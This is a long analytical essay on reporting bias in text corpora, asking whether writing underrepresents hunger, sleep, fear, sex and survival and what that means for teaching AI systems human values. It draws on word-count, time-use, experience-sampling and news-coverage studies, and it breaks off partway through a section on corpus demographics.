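# Do pretraining corpora underrepresent basic human drives, and what follows for value learning

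## The question and the argument behind it

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn about people mostly from what people have written, and writing is a selective record of life. A diarist may write a full page about a quarrel with a brother but not mention the day's twenty thousand or so breaths, three meals or seven hours of sleep, because any reader will assume them. If a model were trained only on diaries, its training data would include many quarrels but hardly any mention of breathing.

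Reporting bias is the gap between how often something happens or is true and how often people write about it. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) used the term for a problem with programs that gather general knowledge from text, and illustrated it with counts of words such as "murdered" and "breathed". The question here is whether text underrepresents hunger, sleep, fear, sex and the wish to stay alive in the same way. If it does, language models may represent people's motives inaccurately, and plans to teach machines human values from text may have the same flaw.

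### From text to a model, and from a model to values

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text, mostly from the web and books, on which a language model first learns to predict the next word. Suppose it contains the sentence "She had not eaten since breakfast, so she stopped at the bakery." The training program feeds the model everything before "bakery", and the model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "bakery", the word the writer used, gets a slightly higher probability next time. It repeats this step over billions of examples, which according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but has not yet been trained to behave as an assistant.

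This procedure checks the model's guesses against what writers wrote, not against the world, so the model does well by matching the text, including its omissions. But even though the bakery sentence never uses the word "hungry", a model that had somehow learned the link between missed meals and bakeries would guess the sentence's last word better than one that had not.

Post-training, which follows pretraining, turns a base model into an assistant. People write example answers for the model to imitate, as the University of New Mexico explains in a teaching series on language models. People also rate the model's own answers, and further training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. The raters are a second source of evidence about human beings, because they need food and sleep themselves and would mark down an answer that told a starving man to meditate. However, they can correct only problems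 that appear in the answers they rate.

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from evidence, instead of giving it a written list. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes the task as building systems that first learn human values and then act in accordance with them. LessWrong's *Value Learning* page credits the idea to a 2011 paper by Daniel Dewey. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, explains why a written list is inadequate. An instruction to cure cancer, for example, does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people as test subjects. The programmers would have to add every such exclusion by hand, and they cannot be sure of having thought of them all. Nobody can write out a rule for spotting cats in a video either, but programs learn to spot them from examples, and value learning tries to do the same with human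 values.

The traditional story about incomplete lists involves food. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) retells a version in which Midas had not considered his wish to eat and to hug the people he loved, and he died as a result. Gold was his proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what someone actually wants and may capture only part of it.

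Inverse reinforcement learning, an established method of value learning, infers what people want from their behaviour. As *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) notes, it assumes that people act effectively to get what they want. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise uses "value learning" for deriving explicit values from human demonstrations. Values can also be learned from text, and the worry about basic drives concerns this method. Language models already do this to some extent, though nobody planned it. Heylighen argues that authors mostly write what their readers will find morally acceptable, so a program that predicts their sentences also reproduces their judgments. For example, it will almost never complete "Killing innocent people is" with "OK".

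### Which motives count as basic

A basic drive is a motive that nearly all humans share because of their biology, such as hunger, thirst, sleep, avoiding pain, fear, sex, attachment to other people and staying alive. People can disagree about borderline cases, and psychology has two longer lists to compare this one with.

The better known comes from the American psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose *A Theory of Human Motivation* (1943) sorted human needs into five levels. The lowest level contains the physiological needs. Hunger, thirst and sex are the classic examples, but it also includes sleepiness and the body's regulation of its oxygen, salt, water and temperature. Maslow didn't try to list every physiological need, because the number depends on how finely one describes them. The second level is safety, which is obvious in a frightened child but appears in a comfortable adult only as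 a preference for secure jobs, savings accounts and insurance. The third is love, which covers friends, a partner, children and a place in a group. Maslow kept sex separate from love because he thought it could be studied as a purely physical need. The fourth is esteem, which includes achievement, independence and reputation. The highest is self-actualization, the desire to become everything one is capable of becoming.

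The levels form an order of urgency. Someone who lacks food, safety, love and esteem all at once will most probably want food most. Someone who has eaten turns to other things because, as Maslow wrote, "a want that is satisfied is no longer a want." Psychologists dispute the ordering, and a page on Maslow at Illinois State University calls the theory highly influential but its empirical support very limited. Maslow himself said the order was much less rigid than he had made it sound. He listed seven kinds of exception, including martyrs, people who put self-esteem before love, and born creators who go on creating while their other needs go unmet. Another is people who have never known chronic hunger, who tend to underrate it and regard food as rather unimportant. This exception matters here because many of the people who write are presumably in that position.

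The psychologist Steven Reiss drew up the other catalogue, sixteen basic desires with no ranking that holds for everyone. Eating and physical activity are the clearly bodily ones. Family, romance, acceptance, social contact, status, power and vengeance concern other people. The remaining seven are curiosity, order, tranquility, saving, independence, honor and idealism. Reiss divides the social motives more finely than Maslow but the bodily ones less so, with no separate entries for thirst, sleep or breathing, possibly because he wanted to describe how individuals differ in what they put first, and everyone shares these needs. *MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well language models reason about motives, combines the catalogues by filing Reiss's desires under Maslow's levels.

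Most basic drives belong to Maslow's two lowest levels, though attachment extends into the love needs. The definition excludes esteem and self-actualization, as well as Reiss's idealism and honor. If a model did very well on ambition but poorly on tiredness, a test of the worry that averaged over all motives would hide the gap.

### What "underrepresented" can mean

The claim that a corpus underrepresents hunger could mean that writers seldom mention it, that they mention it less than its share of life would warrant, or that they seldom give it as the reason for someone's actions. People often conflate these claims, but one can be true of a corpus while another is false.

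In a hypothetical year, the diarist eats 1,095 meals and mentions 60 of them. She has six quarrels and records all six. Meals appear in her diary ten times as often as quarrels, yet they are heavily underrepresented relative to her life, because she leaves out about seventeen of every eighteen meals and none of the quarrels. Of the 60 entries about meals, 57 describe the company or the fish. Only three report that she did something because she was hungry, such as leaving a party early or snapping at a colleague. A program could therefore learn very little from this diary about hunger as a cause of behavior.

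A text can mention a drive rarely and still present it as a reason for what people do. A town chronicle might mention hunger only twice in four hundred pages, both times to explain why a crowd broke into the granary. A comfortable American's memoir that mentions starvation once may not underrepresent it at all. Maslow pointed out that the average American who says "I am hungry" is feeling appetite, and experiences life-and-death hunger only by accident.

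"Share of life" also needs a defined measure, because a low count proves little without an expected count to compare it with. Measuring by hours would imply that roughly a third of all text should be about sleep, which no one believes. Measuring by number of occasions would put breathing ahead of everything else. Importance, in the sense of what people would give up last, is closer to what a value learner needs, but it is much harder to measure.

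For motive attribution, which is judging why someone acted as they did, the omission of people's reasons matters more than how rarely text mentions basic drives. Gordon and Van Durme include these reasons in their list of knowledge that they hypothesize writers do not state. People do things "to get food or possessions or pleasure, to avoid suffering or loss", and we learn this so early, or are born with so much of it, that nobody needs to write it down.

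### The argument in four premises

Put together, the worry runs as follows.

1. Text underreports the obvious.
2. Basic drives are among the obvious.
3. Language models take their picture of people from what text reports.
4. Learning values from text relies on that picture.

Therefore the values so learned will slight basic needs.

Soares made a closely related argument before the present generation of chatbots, about examples that people would label by hand. If a training set marked happy people as good and suffering people as bad, a system might conclude that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are what matters, and build mechanical dolls that smile. The training set would include no smiling doll marked as worthless, because it would not have occurred to its makers that the system needed such an example. Soares asked how many other "too obvious" insights might be missing in the same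 way. The four premises extend this idea from a small labelled set to the whole written record.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true. Writers might generally leave out the obvious but still write a great deal about sex and fear, which are universal but not dull. The second premise would then hold for breathing and sleep but fail for many other drives. The third premise depends heavily on the word "reports", because a sentence can convey information that its writer never asserts. In Gordon and Van Durme's example, "Both my legs hurt", the speaker asserts pain and presupposes, or takes for granted, that people have two legs. If models learn from presuppositions as well as assertions, they may learn more about people than a count of assertions would suggest. The fourth premise describes a value learner that has only text, but a designer could add ratings, observed behaviour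 or other evidence.

The argument also risks equivocating between how often hunger is mentioned and how often it appears as a reason for acting. The diary makes the first premise persuasive by comparing mentions with life. But reaching the conclusion by way of misjudged motives requires hunger to be scarce as a reason, and the chronicle shows that this doesn't follow from scarce mentions. The word "slight" is ambiguous too. A system might omit sleep entirely from the things people value, as Midas omitted food, or it might include sleep but rank it too low.

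### Knowing a drive, weighting it and having it

A model has knowledge of hunger if it can state the facts and apply them, for example by predicting that a woman who has gone two days without food will want some, may be irritable and might steal. Weighting is how much hunger counts against other considerations. A model may have the information that people get hungry at lunchtime and still attribute a man's walking out of a meeting at half past one to wounded pride. When planning a shelter's budget, it may mention meals but allocate the money to counselling. Researchers can measure weighting separately from knowledge. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), for instance, compared people's rankings of single words and phrases, including "Breathing", with those of reward models, the scoring programs that stand in for human raters during post-training.

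The four premises concern what a model knows about people and how much weight it gives that knowledge. They don't address whether a model has drives of its own, or would behave as though it did. Heylighen grants that language models imitate human value judgments with remarkable fidelity, but maintains that they have only "acquired preferences", whereas living things have inherent values. A thirsty animal will travel a long way to find water. If a data centre loses power, the program running there stops, and on Heylighen's account it would do nothing to restore the supply. Experiments would be needed to find out whether training on human writing could still lead a model to behave as though it wanted to survive.

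Knowledge does not by itself create motivation. Soares points out that people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. Similarly, an AI system could understand human hunger completely and do nothing about it unless its makers had built it to care about what people want. The system would not need to feel hunger to care in this way. A nurse who has just had lunch can still see that a patient needs to eat and put that ahead of paperwork.

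## Why writing leaves out what everyone knows

The standard explanation of why text underreports the obvious comes from the philosopher Grice. *Logic and Conversation* (1975) describes talk as a cooperative activity in which people try to contribute whatever the exchange needs at that point. Speakers generally follow several maxims, or rules of thumb, and expect each other to follow them. Under the maxim of quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the purpose of the exchange requires, and should not be "more informative than is required". Grice compared this to mending a car, where someone who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.

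Grice's rule against saying too much would explain why people don't mention breathing in their diaries, but he had doubts about it. He called it "disputable", because a person who says too much may only be wasting time, and because a separate maxim, "Be relevant", might make it unnecessary. Still, he noticed that surplus information can mislead, since listeners assume that the speaker had a reason for giving it. In one of his examples, a man asks how a mutual friend is getting on in his job at a bank, and is told that the friend likes his colleagues and "hasn't been to prison yet". This is true of almost everyone who works in a bank, so a speaker who mentions it seems to be hinting at something.

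Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, tested how readers react to statements of the obvious. Readers of passages such as "John went grocery shopping. He paid the cashier!" tended to infer that John does not usually pay. They were far less likely to infer this without an exclamation mark or another sign that the speaker particularly wanted to convey the remark. Stating the obvious can therefore mislead readers, though mostly when the writer stresses it. The researchers also point out that redundant remarks are common in natural conversation, so the maxim has many exceptions.

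Experiments with colour words suggest how strong the tendency is. In *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, speakers identified objects aloud with phrases such as "the tomato" or "the yellow tomato". The more typical an object's colour was, the fewer speakers mentioned it, with a correlation of -0.86 (-1 would be a perfect inverse relation). *When redundancy is useful* (2019) found the same pattern, although its speakers sometimes named a colour that wasn't needed to identify the object.

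People do this outside the laboratory too. *Language selectively encodes atypical features of the world* collected nearly 5,000 adjective-noun pairs from everyday speech and had people rate how typical each pair was. Adults talking to adults, parents talking to children, and children themselves all used adjectives mainly for atypical features, such as a carrot being purple. According to Bergey's 2023 dissertation, researchers recorded the parents and children in the homes of 64 Chicago-area families every four months until the children were nearly five. Parents of the youngest children mentioned typical features slightly more often than parents of older ones. This fits Grice's account, because a one-year-old doesn't yet know that carrots are orange. It also suggests that writing for people who are still learning, such as picture books and textbooks, should leave out less than writing for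 adults who already know the material.

### Gordon and Van Durme's counts

Gordon and Van Durme wanted to show that such omissions distort text on a large scale. Their main source was a Google table of how often words and short phrases occur in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. They also used Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims such as "A person may hug a person". Knext had extracted 73 million distinct claims from newspapers, books, Wikipedia, blogs and other sources.

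For body parts, they counted phrases such as "my eyes" and "her spleen". Eyes appeared 18,455,030 times and spleens 47,216 times, a ratio of about 390 to one, although nearly everybody has both. Among verbs, "murdered" appeared 2,843,529 times, "breathed" 725,034 times and "hugged" 610,040 times. Even combined, "breathed", "inhaled" and "exhaled" appeared a third less often than "murdered". "Was late" appeared 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times, a ratio of about fifteen to one. "Won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race", even though most races have at least as many losers as winners.

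The most convincing counts in the same table may be those for "inhaled", which appears 984,613 times, and "exhaled", which appears only 168,985 times. People breathe in exactly as often as they breathe out, so the gap cannot reflect how often each happens. Writers probably mention inhaling more because people inhale smoke, fumes and medicines, which are usually more noteworthy than what they exhale.

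The Knext results are a reason not to rely too heavily on any one comparison. Among the program's claims, breathing outnumbers murder by 41,215 to 16,890, the reverse of the paper's best-known result. Gordon and Van Durme explain that a single filter causes this by discarding any claim about murder that doesn't name a victim.

### Working back from text to the world

Nobody knows how often most human actions occur, so it is hard to say how distorted the counts are. Transport accidents are an exception. Gordon and Van Durme compared mentions of phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" with US government statistics for 2006. The last column here shows the number of mentions per crash.

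| Vehicle | Crashes in the US, 2006 | Mentions in the web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | about 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | about 2.7 |
| Airplane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 |

By this measure, writers mention a plane crash roughly 18,000 times as readily as a car crash. A program that estimated crash frequency from mentions alone would attribute 23% of all crashes on the list to planes, when the real share is about one in 54,000. It would also rank plane crashes as more than twice as common as motorcycle crashes, though motorcycles crash about 650 times as often as planes per mile travelled.

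The figures for mentions per crash are rough because the web text covers crashes from every year and country, as well as crashes in films, and thousands of pages may discuss one disaster. But with a factor of 18,000, even large errors of this kind would hardly put the direction of the effect in doubt.

The same arithmetic can be put as a simple model:

mentions in text ∝ real frequency × reporting chance

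The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The reporting chance is how readily people write about an event once it has happened. Strictly speaking it is a rate, since a single plane crash can produce thousands of mentions. Comparing two kinds of event, A and B, gives:

mentions of A ÷ mentions of B = (frequency of A ÷ frequency of B) × (reporting chance of A ÷ reporting chance of B)

For planes and cars, the left side is about 0.35. On the right, the frequencies have a ratio of about 1 to 52,000 and the reporting chances a ratio of about 18,000 to 1, which multiply to 0.35. Someone who has only the text knows only the 0.35 and can't work out the two ratios on the right from that one number. Planes might crash a third as often as cars, with writers reporting both equally readily, or they might crash just as often and get a third as much attention each time. Collecting more text of the same kind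 doesn't help, because doubling the corpus doubles both counts and leaves their ratio unchanged.

A reader who knew how often events get reported could recover their true number from the text. For example, dividing 1,748,832 mentions by 0.4028 mentions per crash gives back the 4.3 million car crashes. But the 0.4028 was itself calculated from the accident statistics. Counts over time have the same weakness. *Assessing socio-economic climate impacts from text data* (2026) warns that a rise in reported climate damage may come from changes in reporting rather than more damage.

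In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) provide the data needed to do the same calculation for ordinary human actions. They estimated from US figures that a person takes about 660 million breaths and eats about 86,000 times in a lifetime, and that one death in 229 is a murder. They also counted verbs that follow the word "person" in the same Google data. Dividing each action's share of the text by its lifetime frequency shows that writers are more than a trillion times as likely to mention a given murder as a given breath. The chance of being mentioned varies enormously even among dull daily activities, since it is about 27,000 times as high for an occasion of eating as for a breath.

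These figures are even rougher than the crash figures. Shwartz and Choi counted "killed" together with "murdered", which inflates the result for murder. In their data, people are most often "named" or "called", at about a quarter of the total, presumably because "a person named" is such a common phrase. The choice of phrase can shift a count by a large factor, regardless of how often the event happens in the world.

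Estimating the chance that people report something requires a second record of what happened, which photographs can provide. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) split the chance that a caption mentions something into the chance that it is in the picture and the chance that people mention it when it is. They could check the first part against separate labels listing the objects in each photograph. Even the most underreported object appeared in captions about half as often as in the pictures. This distortion is small compared with the one for plane crashes, possibly because a caption writer's task is mostly to list what is there.

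Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, went further by varying how likely people were to report a fact while keeping the facts the same. They had people caption the same 100 photographs under four sets of instructions. Under instructions from a widely used caption collection, 2% of the captions mentioned that something was absent or not the case, compared with 52% under instructions that asked for this. Kamath and colleagues argue that a request would not have made so much difference if such facts were simply hard to put into words. The captioners could see what was missing but left it out because nobody had asked for it.

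The usual statistical methods for incomplete data assume that the gaps are random with respect to the missing facts. *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions*, by Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues, shows why this assumption fails for text. A reporter who writes that Denver won a football game doesn't need to add that the other team lost. News stories about 55 games from the 2010 season stated who won or who lost, but not both, for 98.2% of the games. Random omission would have produced this pattern for only 47.9%. The difference was much smaller in an older set of 56 games that software had extracted from news articles, at 57.1% against 49.8%, so the size of the effect depends on the data. Still, writers are most likely to leave out the facts that readers can most easily work out, so methods that treat the gaps as random will give biased answers.

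Gordon and Van Durme relate a story from Douglas Lenat, the creator of Cyc, a program that researchers built by hand to hold common-sense knowledge. Lenat said Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous. All the people it had information about from that period were famous, because those are the people whose lives get written down.

### What makes people report something

Grice's maxim can explain why people seldom write about breathing, but not why they write so much about murder. Gordon and Van Durme add that people also try to be interesting, which they consider more a psychological or social matter than a linguistic one. Doppa, Sorower and colleagues note in *Learning rules from incomplete examples via implicit mention models* (2011) that newsworthy things tend to be rare. Gordon and Van Durme use Grice's maxim and the pressure to be interesting to derive five hypotheses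 about reporting.

One reason writing leaves out what everyone knows is that the more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the main point of what they say. Nobody describes "the man with two legs" or says "I paid for the book and then I owned it." People do say that they crashed the car and it was a total loss, since a crash might have done less damage. But people also leave out unusual facts that are trivial. A scratch on someone's left bicep may be less common than pregnancy, but hardly anyone would write about it.

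How often events get reported also varies by genre. Sports pages overreport games compared with crimes, and encyclopedias and novels differ in which events they describe. The chance that eating or breathing gets reported in a corpus is therefore an average over the mixture of novels, news and web pages its makers collected. A different mixture would give different counts for the same world.

The two remaining hypotheses matter most for basic drives, and they have opposite implications. One is that the more people value something, the more likely they are to give information about it, even when the information is unsurprising. In a report on a California forest fire, readers want to know about destroyed homes, deaths and injuries, and most care less about the chipmunks. People also mention brown hair more often than red hair (594,997 mentions to 382,989), although brown is less surprising.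 Red hair is still mentioned far more often than its share of the population would suggest, so being unusual still makes something more likely to be mentioned.

If this hypothesis is right, it counts against the worry. Almost everyone values food, safety and staying alive, so writers should mention them often even though they surprise nobody. The murder count may be an example. Someone who learned about people from those 2.8 million uses of "murdered" would badly overestimate how often people kill each other, but would be unlikely to conclude that people don't mind dying. The bias that makes text a poor record of how often things happen may preserve evidence of how much they matter. Gordon and Van Durme allow that text frequencies are sometimes more useful than real ones. If a program knows only that John is a person, it is more useful to infer that he probably has a job and lives somewhere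 than that he has skin cells.

The forest fire example also suggests where this protection would fail. The report mentions only the homes that burned. On an ordinary evening the residents value their homes just as much, but no newspaper mentions it. By the same reasoning, we would expect a lot of writing about famine and little about ordinary meals, in line with Maslow's observation that a satisfied want stops being a want. A program could learn from accounts of famine that food matters to people who lack it, but it would have to infer that food also matters to people who have just eaten, even though they don't write about it.

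The other hypothesis, that people never write down some basic knowledge, would support the worry most. Most of Gordon and Van Durme's examples are physical, such as that people can't walk through walls, but they also include people's reasons for acting. In the formula, the reporting chance for this knowledge would be zero. Someone could scale up the few mentions that a low chance leaves, but with a chance of zero, the text would look the same however often people acted out of hunger.

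The claim seems too strong, at least for motives. Maslow stated in print in 1943 that hungry people are driven by hunger, and psychology textbooks have repeated it ever since. Writers may also give instances of a general rule that they rarely state. Hardly anyone writes that people do things to get food, but a novelist may well write that a boy stole a loaf because he had not eaten since Tuesday. Gordon and Van Durme count neither statements of the rule nor instances of it. They also accept that unstated knowledge can show up indirectly, in what a sentence presupposes, and suggest ways to extract it.

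### How far the counts reach

There is good evidence, from more than one corpus, that people underreport what is typical. "Green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of books, according to *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022). *The World of an Octopus* (2021) found that writers mention colour less often for things that come in only one colour. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of the captions in a web collection of billions describe where one object is in relation to another. They also found that captions written by OpenAI's GPT-4 leave out some of the same things as captions written by people, so adding machine-written text to a corpus won't necessarily fill the gaps.

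The famous numbers, including the ratio of murders to breaths, are less reliable than the general finding and too rough to quote as precise measurements. They come from web pages from around 2006, and today's training corpora draw on other sources and filter them differently. They are also counts of single words and short phrases, which have more than one use. "Murdered" can describe victims as well as killers. Counts of "breathed" miss phrases such as "took a breath" and "out of breath", and they include passages in novels where the word means "whispered".

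More importantly for basic drives, none of this evidence concerns motives. Gordon and Van Durme counted body parts, actions, accidents and prizes. Breathing is a bodily need, but people almost never do anything in order to breathe unless they are choking or under water, so a low count for "breathed" is weak evidence of how writers treat hunger or fear as reasons. A direct test would count sentences like "he left early because he was hungry" and compare them with how often hunger actually makes people leave early. Counting the sentences would take some effort, and there are no statistics on the actual frequency like those for accidents.

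## How much text says about hunger, sleep, sex, fear and death

The second premise, that basic drives are among the obvious things writers leave out, may hold for some drives but not others. Writers rarely mention that a character slept last night because readers assume it, but newspapers can cover a single killing for a week. Testing the premise requires measuring how large a part each drive plays in people's lives and how much people write about it.

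### Two records of daily life

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026) measures how Americans aged 15 and over spend their days. According to the bureau's table *Time spent in detailed primary activities*, they averaged 9.03 hours of sleep a day in 2025, including naps and time lying awake, and 1.11 hours of eating and drinking, or 1.21 with the related travel. Personal care took 9.80 hours, including sleep, and most of the rest was grooming.

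The survey counts only a person's main activity, so lunch at a desk may be recorded as work. It has no separate category for sex, though some may be counted under "personal activities", which the table doesn't define and only 0.2% of people reported on an average day. Hours are also a poor measure of motives, because people can be hungry all morning and then eat in ten minutes, and they aren't pursuing anything while they sleep.

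Experience sampling, which interrupts people at random moments to ask what they are feeling, comes closer. For *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues gave adults in and around Würzburg, Germany, handheld devices that beeped seven times a day within a 14-hour window for a week. At each beep, participants reported whether they had a desire or had had one in the previous half hour. If so, they picked its type from a list, rated its strength from 0 to 7, and reported whether they had resisted it and whether they had acted on it. The 205 participants with usable data responded to about 92% of the beeps and reported 7,827 desires.

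Eating came first, at 28.1% of all desires, followed by sleep (10.3%) and nonalcoholic drinks (8.6%). Together, these three bodily needs made up 47% of the total. Media use (8.1%), leisure (7.2%) and social contact (7.1%) came next. Sex, at 4.6%, was slightly less common than tobacco. In *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, Hofmann, Vohs and Baumeister (2012) analysed the same reports by type and found that participants felt desires for sleep and sex most intensely, so a measure that counts only how often people want something will underrate sex.

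The study is a limited record of human life. Nearly three quarters of the participants were students, and their average age was 25. A more serious limit for this question is that the list of desires didn't include safety or escape from danger. Participants could also type in their own desires. Those that fitted no existing type included 13 wishes to cool down from the heat, but the researchers' summary of them doesn't mention danger. People in Würzburg may still have been afraid that week, but the researchers had described a desire as a craving, urge or longing, and few people would describe being nervous about a lump or a dark street in those terms.

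### Counting words about each drive

Psychologists often measure the content of text with LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a program that checks each word against lists for categories such as eating or anger. Its 2001 manual gives the share of words in each category for about 1.6 million words of text. The text includes recorded conversation from 428 speakers, pages from the 30 best-selling paperback novels of 1995, and what people in experiments wrote about unemotional topics, such as their plans for the day.

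| | Hours a day, US | Share of desires, Würzburg | Words in conversation | Words in fiction | Words on ordinary topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating and drinking | 1.11 | 36.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Sleep | 9.03 | 10.3% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Sex | no figure | 4.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Anxiety and fear | no figure | not on the list | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Death | no figure | not on the list | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
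| Work | 3.03 | 3.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The share of desires for eating and drinking leaves out coffee and alcohol. Work isn't a basic drive, but it is useful for comparison.

Percentages in the same row can't be compared directly, because most words in any text are ones like "the", "she" and "with", which have nothing to do with any drive. No topic could reach a share like 36.7%, so the 0.2% for eating doesn't show that text underreports it. But the ratio between two rows means roughly the same thing in each column, so these ratios can be compared across columns, as with plane and car crashes.

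Participants in Würzburg reported about eight desires for food or drink for every desire for sex, while the novels have about as many sexual words as eating words. Relative to how often people want each, novelists therefore give sex about eight times as many words as food. LIWC rounds its shares to one decimal place, so the true factor could be from about five to thirteen. Swearing also inflates this factor, because the list of sexual words includes a common swearword. In conversation, swearwords are as frequent as sexual words, so the conversational figure for sex may be mostly swearing. Even so, it is hard to argue from these numbers that fiction neglects sex.

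Whether fiction underreports sleep compared with food depends on whether we measure life by how people spend their time or by what they want. Americans sleep about eight times as long as they eat, and the novels give the two equal space, so by hours fiction underreports sleep eightfold. But the Würzburg participants wanted food or drink about three and a half times as often as they wanted sleep, so by desires fiction overreports it. I would not put much weight on either figure, since LIWC's sleep list has only 21 entries and includes "bed" and "dreams", which don't always refer to sleep.

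 For a value learner the count of desires is probably the closer measure, because people make few choices while asleep.

How much the novels underreport food relative to work depends on whether the baseline is time or desire. Work takes up 2.7 times as many hours as eating and gets about three times as many words in the novels, so by time the two seem fairly represented. Yet participants wanted food or drink twelve times as often as they wanted to work, so by desire the novels underreport food relative to work by a factor of nearly forty. People mostly work whether or not they feel like it, so counting desires understates work, and the fair figure presumably lies between the two.

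How often a drive appears in text depends at least as much on what people are writing about as on the drive itself. When experimenters asked for plans for the day or descriptions of ordinary events, eating words were more than five times as frequent as in fiction, and sleep words about three times as frequent. When they asked other participants to write about deeply emotional experiences, eating words fell back to 0.2% and words for anxiety and fear rose to 0.6%. Like the captioners in the study by Kamath and colleagues, people can easily write about these things but usually have a different task. A corpus with many diaries and diet forums will therefore contain more about food than one made of novels. That may still not help much with motives, since recipes contain many food words but don't describe anyone's hunger.

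Breathing appears in neither survey and has no category of its own in LIWC, so Gordon and Van Durme's counts remain the main evidence that writers omit it. Thirst is hard to measure separately because LIWC counts drinking with eating, but there is some reason to expect writers to neglect it. Hofmann and colleagues found that the desire for nonalcoholic drinks conflicted least with people's other goals, while the desires for sleep and leisure conflicted most. A novelist can do less with a character who wants a glass of water and gets one than with a character who is desperate to sleep but has an exam in the morning.

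### Violent death and ordinary death

Of these subjects, only death has good official statistics to compare with text. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) took 15 causes that accounted for 76% of American deaths in 2023 and compared each cause's share of those deaths with its share of articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of those deaths but received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths. For terrorism, which killed 16 people in the United States that year, the ratio was over 18,000.

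The size of these factors depends on how the researchers counted. The homicide search terms in Acisu (2025), the methods document for *Does the news reflect what we die from?*, include "assault" and "shooting", which also match articles about violence that killed no one. The coverage count includes articles about terrorism in foreign conflicts, but the death count includes only American deaths. The figure of 18,000 is therefore too high as a measure of how newspapers treat deaths at home. The direction of the disparity is much more secure, because the researchers ignored articles that mentioned a cause only in passing, and the overall shares were very similar when they repeated the search on more than 200 American news sources.

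An earlier comparison found a similar pattern. In 2018 Owen Shen, a student at the University of California, San Diego, compared American death records with Google searches and with articles in the *Guardian* and the *New York Times*. Nieman Lab (2019) reported that the news underrepresented heart disease and kidney disease by a factor of about 10 each, and overrepresented homicide by a factor of about 31. The later comparison's figure for homicide was 43, but the two projects used different methods, so the increase doesn't show that coverage became more skewed.

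Research cited by Our World in Data suggests that a corpus covering many years would not average out the distortion, because changes in death rates explain only a tiny fraction of the changes in coverage. Entertainment has the same bias as the news, with crime dramas among the most successful television series and true crime among the most popular kinds of podcast.

The second premise is therefore false for violent death. Writers are fascinated by it and neglect the deaths most people will have, from causes such as heart disease or cancer. A system that counted articles to learn what people want to be protected from would spend far too much on counterterrorism and too little on controlling blood pressure.

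### Ordinary fear and staying alive

Most fear in a safe country shows up in ordinary acts, such as holding the handrail, slowing down in the rain or leaving a letter from the hospital unopened until after dinner. LIWC can't separate this everyday fear from the kind in a thriller, because its category groups "afraid" with "nervous" and "tense", so a soldier under fire and a student outside an exam room may count the same. Anxiety and fear words are about twice as common as eating words in the novels. This is evidence against the idea that text neglects fear in general, but it is weak evidence about whether text neglects everyday fear.

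Ordinary fear has no equivalent of the death statistics, but the surveys contain some partial evidence. On an average day in 2025, 7.0% of Americans spent time on health-related care of themselves and 4.5% used medical and care services, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Participants in the Würzburg survey named the goals that conflicted with their desires, and 22.9% of the 7,573 goals concerned health. Most of these were about fitness and healthy eating, which may have as much to do with looks as with survival, but 341 were about avoiding damage to health and 14 were about avoiding infection.

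These answers suggest that the wish to stay alive is often a reason not to do something, such as smoking or having another drink. That would make it easy for writers to miss. If a woman wants a cigarette but decides against it because her father died of lung cancer, other people see nothing to report. Her motive is at least as strong as that of someone running from a gunman, and many more people are in her position.

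Overreporting of danger may also distort how common fear seems. Our World in Data cites a Pew survey in which 33% of Americans who often follow local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely follow it. Worried people may seek out crime news, so the survey can't show that the coverage caused their concern. Unlike residents, a language model trained on the same articles can't compare them with what happens in the neighborhood.

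Romance is probably overreported, like dramatic fear, given how many novels and songs are about it. This is a guess, because none of the measures above has a category for romance.

### Whose hunger gets written down

All these comparisons treat writers as a fair sample of humanity. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a corpus of English web pages collected in April 2019 and used to train several early language models. In a sample of 175,000 pages, 51.3% were hosted in the United States. For every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, there were about 340 hosted in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria, although each of these countries has tens of millions of English speakers.

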